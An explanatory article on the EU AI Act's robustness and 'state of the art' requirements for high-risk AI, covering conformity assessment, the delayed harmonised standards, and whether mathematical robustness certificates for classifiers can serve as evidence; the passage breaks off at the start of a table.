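# State-of-the-art robustness requirements for high-risk AI, and whether robustness certificates can meet them

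## What do robustness, a certificate and conformity mean?

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its developers expected. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to make those systems accurate, robust and secure, taking the state of the art into account. Providers must show that they have done this before the systems go on the market.

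Separately, computer scientists have developed ways to prove that a model's output will stay the same for every input in a stated set. They call such a proof a robustness certificate. It is not obvious whether a certificate could fulfil the legal duty, or even part of it, partly because lawyers and computer scientists use the same words, especially "robust" and "certified", to mean different things.

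### Disturbances and attacks

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a loan applicant, to one of several classes. Researchers have known for more than a decade that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong answer. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Fog, a dirty lens or a hospital's new scanner can also cause errors, but nobody chooses these natural disturbances to do harm.

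The difference between accidental disturbances and attacks affects what is worth measuring. Fog and dirt occur with some frequency, so it makes sense to ask how often the system fails. An attacker looks for the worst case and can use it every time once it is found. A failure that would occur once in a billion random trials may therefore be negligible as an accident but serious if an attacker can exploit it. The AI Act makes roughly the same distinction. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and treats cybersecurity as a separate subject. Computer scientists tend to use "robustness" for resilience to both accidents and attacks.

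Before testing or proving robustness, people have to define the perturbation set, the altered inputs to consider. For photographs, a common choice is every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small fixed amount. The choice should follow from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes do the most damage, while one who can only send inputs and read the answers has to use trial and error. Putting a sticker on a road sign changes a small patch a great deal and leaves the rest alone, so stickers need a different perturbation set from faint changes to every pixel. Natural disturbances involve no attacker, so their perturbation set has to come from the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is intended to work.

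### A certificate worked by hand

For example, a classifier with two inputs, a and b, might compute the score 2a − b + 0.5 and answer "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. When a and b are both 1, the score is 1.5, so the classifier answers "yes".

If someone moves each input by at most e, up or down, the score can fall by at most 3e, because lowering a by e takes off 2e and raising b by e takes off another e. As long as 3e is less than 1.5, which means e is below 0.5, the score stays above zero and the answer stays "yes". This is a complete robustness certificate. It covers all of the infinitely many points in a square around (1, 1) without testing any of them. At e = 0.5 the guarantee no longer holds, because a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 give a score of exactly zero.

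Suppose e is 0.52 instead. Inputs that change the answer now exist, but they fill only a small triangle in one corner of the square, about 1/1,200 of its area. A tester who tries a thousand points at random has more than a 40% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who knows the weights can pick the corner directly, at a = 0.48 and b = 1.52, where the score is −0.06. Unlike the certificate for e below 0.5, a clean test record therefore depends on which points the tester chose.

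The same arithmetic, dividing the size of the score by the sum of the sizes of the weights, works for any linear score. It also suggests why tiny changes can matter so much with images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each had a weight of 0.01, moving every number by 0.001 could shift the score by about 1.5, the whole margin in the example above.

A certificate is also meaningful only with its perturbation set. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance that the point (a, b) moves, and not to each input separately, the score falls by at most e times the square root of 5, and the decision is safe for e up to about 0.67. For the same classifier and the same point, the claim "certified to 0.6" is therefore true if the limit is on straight-line distance, but false if it is on each input separately.

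A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. If the correct answer at (1, 1) is "no", the certificate proves that the model will keep giving the wrong answer when the input changes slightly. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. A model that classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, with certificates for 60 of those 90, has an accuracy of 90% and a certified accuracy of 60%.

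The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. It is harder for large neural networks, where a method for proving robustness may overestimate how far the score can move. The method can then fail to certify an input that has no adversarial example. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that input. Quite often, though, both the attack and the proof fail, and it remains unknown whether the model is robust there.

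### From legal requirement to CE marking

EU product law leaves most technical detail to standards. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, place the Act within the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 template that underlies many EU product laws. Legislators write general requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn these into technical specifications, known as harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, which list robustness and cybersecurity separately.

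A finished standard has no special legal force until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system built to the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that meets a requirement another way has to show conformity without the presumption. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, documents that offer only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption. Providers have no robustness standard to rely on yet, since the only standard published by October 2026 concerned quality management, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

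*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include the robustness duty. If the system fulfils them, the provider affixes the CE marking, which is the provider's own declaration that the system conforms. The marking gives the system access to the EU market, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that it gives no protection against product liability.

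### Who carries out the assessment

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act; the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Or it may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires assessment by an outside body. Annex I lists those product laws in Sections A and B.

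*Article 43* of the EU AI Act assigns the conformity assessment procedures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of them and set new dates.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute "common specifications"; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
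| Other listed uses, such as education, employment and credit (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I, Section A) | Usually a notified body; the manufacturer alone where the product law allows it and harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements too | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft, vehicles and machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Whoever the sector's own law names | When that law takes up the requirements; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

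For most of the uses in Annex III (second row), no outsider examines the evidence of robustness before the system goes on sale. The provider follows internal control, the procedure in the EU AI Act's *Annex VI*, and checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. Providers of biometric systems may do the same only if the standards or common specifications exist. Otherwise they have to go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess such systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

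Under the Act's own procedure, in Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's organisation as well as the system. It assesses the quality management system and keeps it under surveillance afterwards, examines the technical documentation, and may run tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, under the original Act, the procedures for some regulated products involved no assessment of the quality system. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added one but dropped the compulsory examination of the technical documentation, so in some cases a body could have approved the organisation without assessing the AI. The adopted regulation requires both the quality system assessment and the documentation examination.

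They also object that gaps in the product law carry over into the AI Act, and this objection still stands. An AI component counts as high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices need no such assessment, even in the higher risk classes, so the Act's robustness requirement does not apply to the AI inside them.

### Two things called certification

The Act's definitions use "certification" in the administrative sense. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a conformity assessment body carries out "testing, certification and inspection" for others. When such a body certifies a product, it attests that it has examined the product and found that it meets stated requirements. People can rely on that attestation because a national accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent, usually against an international standard for organisations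 that certify products, processes and services.

A robustness certificate needs no authority behind it, because anyone with the model's weights and the proof can check the reasoning. But it covers only a model, usually for one input at a time, whereas a conformity assessment covers a whole system, including its documentation and the organisation behind it. A provider could pass the assessment without any robustness certificates, or hold thousands and still fail over its data or its arrangements for human oversight.

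A certificate also goes out of date more easily than a conformity assessment, because it is void as soon as the weights change. If retraining changes the weight on b in the small classifier from −1 to −2, the score at (1, 1) drops to 0.5 and can now move by 4e, so the safe limit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125. A conformity assessment stays valid through many such updates. The EU AI Act requires a new one only after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

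### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply to providers yet. The original Act would have applied them to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amending regulation moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research note says the legislators adopted that regulation on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, dates Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

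Some of the other changes directly affect robustness requirements. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so robustness requirements for AI in machines will come through amendments to the machinery regulation. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular requirements, including robustness, because a product law already gives equivalent protection. A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

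A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model of system before the relevant date may keep selling units of that type and model without any assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

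## What does the law require when it refers to the state of the art?

The phrase "state of the art" comes from Article 8(1) of the AI Act, which governs how providers meet all the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, documentation and human oversight. Article 15, which contains the robustness duty, does not use the phrase. The Act's definitions cover neither "robustness" nor "state of the art", so both terms must take their meaning from the surrounding provisions and from older laws that use the same words. The European Union amended much of the Act in 2026 but did not change Articles 8, 9 and 15 or Annex IV.

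### Which words bind and which qualify

In the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, Article 8(1) requires high-risk systems to comply with the requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Providers must meet the requirements but only have to consider the state of the art, so a provider that knows of a common method and has a good reason to use another can still comply.

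The Act's preamble is stricter than Article 8(1). In the copy on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, systems should reach an appropriate level of robustness "in accordance with" the generally acknowledged state of the art. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and cannot add a duty that the articles do not contain, so Article 8(1) prevails.

The detailed duties are on three more European Commission pages. *Article 9* covers risk management and testing, *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and *Annex 4* covers the technical documentation.

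| Provision | What the provider has to do | Words that qualify the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5) | Eliminate or reduce risks through design, and leave only a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Article 9(8) | Test before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| Article 15(1) | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep performance consistent throughout the lifecycle | "appropriate level" |
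| Article 15(3) | Declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | None |
| Article 15(4) | Make the system resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies | "as resilient as possible" |
| Article 15(4), for systems that keep learning after sale | Prevent biased outputs from feeding back into later inputs | "as far as possible" |
| Article 15(5) | Make the system resilient against attackers, with measures against AI-specific attacks | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks"; "where appropriate" |
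| Annex IV, point 2(g) | Record the robustness metrics, the test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | None |

The middle column contains real obligations. A provider that ran no tests before selling its system, or that chose its pass mark after seeing the results, would breach Article 9(8) however good the system was. But the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold. For example, the maker of a system that reads X-rays could decide in advance that the error rate on images from an unfamiliar scanner must stay below 2%. Article 9 provides no way to judge whether 2% is strict enough or whether the error rate is the right metric. When testing against attacks, the provider must also decide what the probability in the threshold refers to, such as the share of test images on which a particular attack succeeds.

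The table omits Article 15(2) because it concerns the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", with no deadline. Until these exist, providers have to justify their own choices. In the documentation required by Annex IV, they must explain why the performance metrics suit the system and, if they have not applied harmonised standards, describe in detail how they met the requirements instead. Under Article 13, providers must also tell customers, in the instructions for use, the level of robustness for which they tested the system and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

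Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". The second phrase probably means as resilient as the system can be while still doing its job, which is still more demanding than "appropriate" alone. A literal reading would oblige providers to adopt any technique that made their systems slightly more resilient, whatever its other effects. That is hard to reconcile with Article 15(1), which also requires accuracy, and with Article 9(4), which expects providers to balance the requirements against each other, because training a model to withstand altered inputs often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

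### Does the Act name any method?

Article 15(5) lists AI-specific threats, including manipulated training data ("data poisoning"), manipulated pre-trained components ("model poisoning"), adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. The paragraph does not require particular tools, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. One provider might retrain its model, while another might filter out suspicious inputs or restrict who can send inputs.

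Article 15(4) comes closest to naming a technique. Under it, providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the preamble, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies. Such redundancy does not make the model itself more robust. For example, an infusion pump that returns to a fixed dose whenever its AI controller produces an implausible value could be robust under Article 15(4), even if the controller is easily disrupted.

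Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The requirements for high-risk systems contain no such wording, and the Act never mentions formal verification, randomised smoothing or certified accuracy. It therefore does not require providers of high-risk systems to use any of these techniques.

A provider that takes no measures against adversarial examples still needs a reason why none were appropriate. That reason might be easy to give for software that receives data only from a hospital's own laboratory equipment, and very hard to give for a face-recognition gate at a border.

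### Faults and attackers

Article 15 of the Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4, on errors, faults and inconsistencies, roughly covers natural disturbances. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and expressly includes adversarial examples. The Act therefore treats resistance to adversarial examples, the subject of most research on robustness certificates, as cybersecurity. A provider that offers such a certificate as evidence of "robustness" in the legal sense may be citing it under the wrong paragraph.

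The match is not perfect. Suppose a job applicant hides white text on a white background in a CV to raise its score in a sorting system. The employer invited the applicant to send a CV, so in one sense the applicant is authorised. The more natural reading is that the applicant was not authorised to manipulate the score, so paragraph 5 would cover the trick. If a court disagreed, the provider might still have to deal with it under paragraph 4, which covers inconsistencies that arise from interaction with people.

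A mathematical proof that covers every input in a perturbation set holds whether an attacker or a dirty lens caused the change. It could therefore count under both paragraphs, as long as the set contains the disturbances that the system will meet.

The division matters for connected products that meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act. They can do this only to the extent that their declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, the AI Act's robustness and accuracy requirements still apply. Under the same recital, the Cyber Resilience Act risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A provider might therefore address adversarial examples under the Cyber Resilience Act and still need separate evidence of robustness to fog and faulty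 sensors under the AI Act.

### Three levels of technical progress

Lawmakers used the phrase "state of the art" long before the AI Act. A well-known account of its meaning comes from an August 1978 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the law under which authorities had licensed a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court held that parliament could set such an open-ended safety standard for nuclear plants, partly because a fixed technical rule would soon become outdated. It also distinguished three formulas that German laws use.

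The least demanding standard is "generally accepted rules of technology". An authority can fairly easily establish what most practitioners accept, but this standard lags behind new developments. "State of the art" refers to the most advanced technical development. A method can belong to the state of the art before most practitioners have adopted it, so authorities and courts have to enter into engineers' disagreements about what is necessary and feasible.

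Nuclear law used the most demanding formula, "the state of science and technology", which requires operators to take every precaution that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build those precautions, the authority must refuse the licence. The court still accepted that some risk will always remain beyond the limits of practical reason, and that citizens have to bear it.

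The AI Act's phrase fits none of these exactly. "Generally acknowledged" recalls the first formula and "state of the art" is the second, and the German version of Article 8(1) mixes them in the same way. The Act also uses "state of the art" without "generally acknowledged", so the qualifier may be more than padding. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, requires "state-of-the-art" security for sensitive personal data that providers use to correct bias. If the difference is deliberate, providers have to meet a lower standard for robustness than for the security of that data. The difference may also be careless drafting, which is not unusual in a law this long.

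The German ruling does not determine what Article 8(1) means, because EU courts interpret EU law independently of national concepts. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the provision. Still, the three levels clarify what the disagreement is about.

### The same phrase in other EU laws

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation uses the phrase "state of the art" with no qualifier, and requires organisations to consider it alongside the cost of implementation and the risks when they choose security measures. The NIS 2 Directive, which covers the cybersecurity of essential services such as energy and hospitals, has a similar requirement and also refers to European and international standards. Articles 8, 9 and 15 of the AI Act do not mention cost, but Recital 64 calls for proportionate measures. A provider can therefore probably still argue that a method costs too much for what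 it achieves, though the Act's text gives this argument less support than data protection law does.

The closest parallel is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, explains that this means what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. When the Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, it similarly noted that the state of the art does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or immature. Neither ISO 14971 nor the Commission's request is a binding definition of the words in Article 8(1), but both suggest a standard somewhere between the first and second levels in the Kalkar decision.

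Product liability law sets a higher standard. A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover it. In Commission v United Kingdom (1997), the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the usual practice in the industry. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps this defence and expressly covers software. So a verification tool that could have exposed a weakness might matter in a claim for damages, even if the AI Act did not require the provider to use it.

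### Is a robustness proof "generally acknowledged"?

If "generally acknowledged" means that experts agree a method works, there is a decent case that methods for proving the robustness of neural networks qualify. Researchers have published such methods for most of a decade. Many of the tools are free to download, and their developers have compared them in a regular competition since 2020. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published a standard in 2023 on using formal methods for this purpose. Specialists do not dispute that a correct proof establishes what it states.

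The opposing argument relies on the word "generally" in Article 8(1), which refers to the state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies as a whole. People who verify neural networks are a small part of that field. If the phrase means good practice, as it does in medical device law, the test is what competent providers normally do. Proofs are far from routine among companies that sell CV-sorting or credit-scoring software. A published method with working code can still be experimental in the sense the Commission had in mind in 2023.

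On balance, the second argument is stronger for large models, but both arguments treat all proof methods alike. A proof for a linear credit-scoring model takes a few lines of arithmetic, and it would be odd to call that immature research. The description is more reasonable for proofs about a large network that processes photographs. Article 8(1) ties the standard to the system's intended purpose, so the answer can reasonably differ between kinds of system.

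The dispute also concerns only what a provider must do. A provider could go further and list certified accuracy among the robustness metrics in its Annex IV documentation, with a threshold fixed in advance as Article 9(8) requires. The reviewer would then have to check whether the perturbation set and the threshold suited the intended purpose, as with any other metric.

The state of the art also affects how much access providers get to a model that someone else built. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, again "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". Many proof methods need the model's weights. If proofs belonged to the state of the art for a given kind of system, the provider would have a better claim to the weights, or at least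 to the supplier's help in running the proof tool. The duty does not cover suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. In 2026 the European Union made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine.

The Act requires the Commission to draw up guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which may clarify some of this before the duties apply. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but market surveillance authorities would probably follow them.

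### When no available method is good enough

A provider might use every acknowledged method and still have a system that is easy to attack. The Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in a 2023 report on the draft Act's cybersecurity requirement that the state of the art in securing AI models is limited. It found that some AI technologies are not ready for high-risk uses unless providers deal with their security weaknesses, and that some weaknesses of emerging technologies cannot be fixed in the model alone. In those cases a provider can comply only by protecting the whole system, for example by controlling who can submit inputs, comparing the model's answer with a second source, or having a person confirm doubtful cases.

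For some systems, such protection is impossible or insufficient. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article that connects the Act with older theories of risk regulation, gives two answers about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they are hard to reconcile. It reads the Act in line with the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. At one point the article concludes that nobody should deploy a system if state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level. Later, in an example about software that balances an electricity grid, it suggests that if nobody yet knows how to remove a risk, the provider might argue that the risk is acceptable until someone does.

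A provider could find support for the second answer in Article 9(3), which limits Article 9 to risks that development, design or adequate technical information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. The provider could argue that if nothing can make the model robust, the weakness falls outside Article 9 and the test of acceptable residual risk does not apply to it.

The text as a whole favours the first answer. Article 9(5) sets two conditions: the provider must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the overall residual risk must be acceptable. If doing everything feasible were always enough, the second condition would have no purpose. Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient, independently of Article 9. And if the argument from Article 9(3) were right, the law would be most lenient towards the systems that providers understand and control least, which is a strange result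 for a safety law.

In 2026, legislators again kept the two conditions separate in the preamble to the new ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. Under the preamble, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and also demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The passage concerns a different part of the Act, so it is only indirect evidence about Article 9, but it suggests the drafters did not think the best available safeguards were automatically good enough.

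On this reading, the AI Act is closer to the nuclear law in the Kalkar case than its modest standard suggests. The generally acknowledged state of the art helps determine which measures a provider must consider, but a system whose residual risk is unacceptable must stay off the market even if nobody could have made it safer. The important difference is who decides. At Kalkar, a licensing authority judged the precautions in advance, whereas for most uses in Annex III the provider itself judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, and an authority may look at that judgement only after the system is on sale. If the authority then finds that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can demand corrective measures under Article 82 even if the system complies with the Act.

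The same article's reliance on reasonable practicability is also open to objection because the British principle weighs cost against safety, whereas Article 9(5) refers to technical feasibility. The same issue arose in EU medical device law. According to the notes to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the directives then in force required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no room for economic considerations. The 2017 regulation then clarified that manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI Act has no such clarification. A provider that rejects a feasible robustness measure would be wiser to show that the measure harms accuracy or usefulness than to rely on its price.

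### Binding rules outside the EU

Binding rules elsewhere offer little more detail about robustness. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* notes that the United States has relied mainly on voluntary risk management guidance at federal level. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer high-impact AI to manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records, but it names no robustness metric or test. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, has an article on reliability that lets each country choose its own measures.

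China has gone further in setting numbers. Its binding rules of 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document details that assessment, including a sample of at least 1,000 test questions and a threshold of at least 90% acceptable answers. The questions mainly check whether the service produces prohibited content. A service could pass and still give a different answer when someone slightly rewords a question.

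## What evidence do the standards ask for?

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no metric or threshold for robustness because legislators left the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for those standards in May 2023. The request calls for robustness specifications that consider likely sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies, as well as the system's interactions with its environment. For systems that keep learning, the specifications should also consider feedback loops. The request also calls for organisational and technical cybersecurity measures against attackers who manipulate training data or feed a model adversarial examples.

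*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) summarises the conditions that the request sets for all the standards. The standards must contain concrete, verifiable technical specifications, and procedures for verification, validation and testing. No standard can cover every intended purpose, so each must at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The maker of a CV-sorting system could therefore expect the standards to offer a choice of suitable robustness tests, but not necessarily to set a pass mark.

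CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for the standards, and then a revised target of early 2026. In October 2025 they agreed to publish some drafts after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

### Where the standards stood in late 2026

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider could follow it fully and still not know how robust its system has to be. In July 2026, the two bodies' joint AI committee was still developing 35 documents, according to a status sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026). The sheet's list of major documents includes some on cybersecurity, risk management and bias, but none on accuracy or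 robustness in general.

A few months earlier the committee had been working on that in its "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), which had two parts. The first covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ISS (2025), the Serbian standards institute. The second covered accuracy and robustness, and the comment period on an early draft closed on 6 January 2026 (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025). The committee then renumbered the series.

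| Part of prEN 18229 | Original subject | Subject in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | Accuracy |
| 5 | None | Robustness |

On its project page for Part 5, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project and lists no draft. DIN gives the same start date for accuracy. Anyone looking for the robustness standard could easily order Part 2 by mistake, because DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" for that part, even though the abstract is about transparency.

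DIN gives no reason for the split on its project pages. It may simply have wanted to give each subject its own part, as the new numbering does. The split also lets DIN issue drafts on the easier subjects without waiting for the harder ones. DIN (2026) issued the draft on human oversight on 7 August, three days after the robustness project began.

The robustness project started just under 16 months before 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems apply. The quality management standard entered public enquiry at the end of October 2025 and was published by July 2026, so it took up to nine months from enquiry to publication. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to be ready for enquiry by about March 2027 to be published before the duties apply, and the Commission would still have to review and cite the standard. This is possible, since the committee can presumably reuse text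 from the joint draft. But providers would be unwise to count on it, and many will probably have to assemble their first evidence of robustness without a presumption of conformity.

### The draft on cybersecurity

Resistance to adversarial examples falls under Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, where the committee has made more progress. It sent a draft standard, prEN 18282, to national standards bodies for enquiry in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only threats specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards.

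National standards bodies and resellers sell the draft. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, which show the subjects the draft covers but not what it requires. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but a draft does not have that status yet.

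According to the contents list, a provider first describes the circumstances in which its system operates and the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. For a face-recognition gate at a border, the circumstances might include an unstaffed camera and travellers who can wear what they like. One vulnerability might be that patterned glasses change the model's answer, and the threat would be a traveller who wears them to pass as someone else.

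For model evasion, which covers adversarial examples, the draft has five headings that repeat the verbs in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The sample defines two of them. Detecting means identifying attacks or attempted attacks, for instance by monitoring the system for deviations from expected behaviour. Controlling means limiting the consequences of an attack over time. At the border gate, an alarm for unusual patterns on a face would count as detection, and also sending every tenth traveller to an officer might count as control, but neither would make the model harder to fool.

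A robustness certificate would fit most naturally under prevention or in the later clause on testing, but no heading mentions certificates or formal verification. The draft also has no normative references (other standards whose content becomes part of its requirements), so it does not require providers to follow the international standard on formal methods for neural networks.

The clause on adversarial testing has separate headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and the assumptions about what the attacker knows. These are the right subjects, but the page numbers in the contents list suggest that the clause covers them briefly. The passage on attacker knowledge shares a page with three other passages. The acceptance criteria, which should determine when a system passes, share a page with two other kinds of testing and the start of the documentation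 chapter.

That page has no room for a table of thresholds by type of system. The annexes do not seem to contain one either, since their headings mention examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures, but not thresholds. The clause most likely requires providers to set and justify acceptance criteria. That would be hard to reconcile with the scope, which includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution is adequate, unless those criteria are qualitative.

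Two principles in the draft's introduction matter for proofs of robustness. The first is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the draft, like a robustness certificate, doesn't guarantee protection against every possible attack. The second allows a provider to use alternative measures if a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. So even if the full text recommended formal verification, a provider with a very large model could probably use other measures and explain why.

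"Reasonably attainable" also sounds more lenient than Article 9(5), which requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. A standard cannot lower a duty in the Act, but once the Commission has cited it, authorities would have to presume that a provider who followed it had complied. By convention, the introduction to a European standard contains no requirements, so the effect of the exception depends largely on whether the later clauses repeat it.

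The draft's definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the Act's. Article 15(5) refers to any input designed to make the model err, while the draft requires "a small perturbation" of a typical or expected input. A large sticker on a road sign might not count as an adversarial example under the draft, but it would still count as model evasion, which the draft defines without any limit on size. Most robustness certificates cover only small changes, so a provider that followed the definition of adversarial examples and overlooked the one for evasion could overestimate how much of the threat its certificates cover.

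### How the international standards treat proof

The most detailed guidance on testing robustness comes from the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, an overview, divides the methods into three kinds. Statistical methods measure how much performance drops under disturbance, formal methods supply mathematical proofs, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

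CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (December 2023) is the European adoption of Part 1. It is a technical report that provides background, and such documents cannot support a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard at one point. They note that Part 2, the standard on formal methods, had not become a European standard when they wrote.

According to the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". ISO and IEC published Part 2 in 2023, and the table of contents of that edition has the same headings for the main concepts (ISO, 2023).

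In a formal assessment, an engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. In the draft's example, a network labels a photograph "car", and the question is whether changing any one pixel to any value could change the label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 840 billion such changes, and a computer testing a thousand a second would need almost 27 years to try them all. A proof can settle the question without testing each change.

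Every requirement applies to a domain, which the draft defines as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. For a face-recognition system, the attributes might include a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face being visible. The perturbation set is normally a small part of this operational domain.

The series distinguishes four properties within the domain. The table's examples for the first two come from *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a robustness guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

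| Property | What an assessor wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
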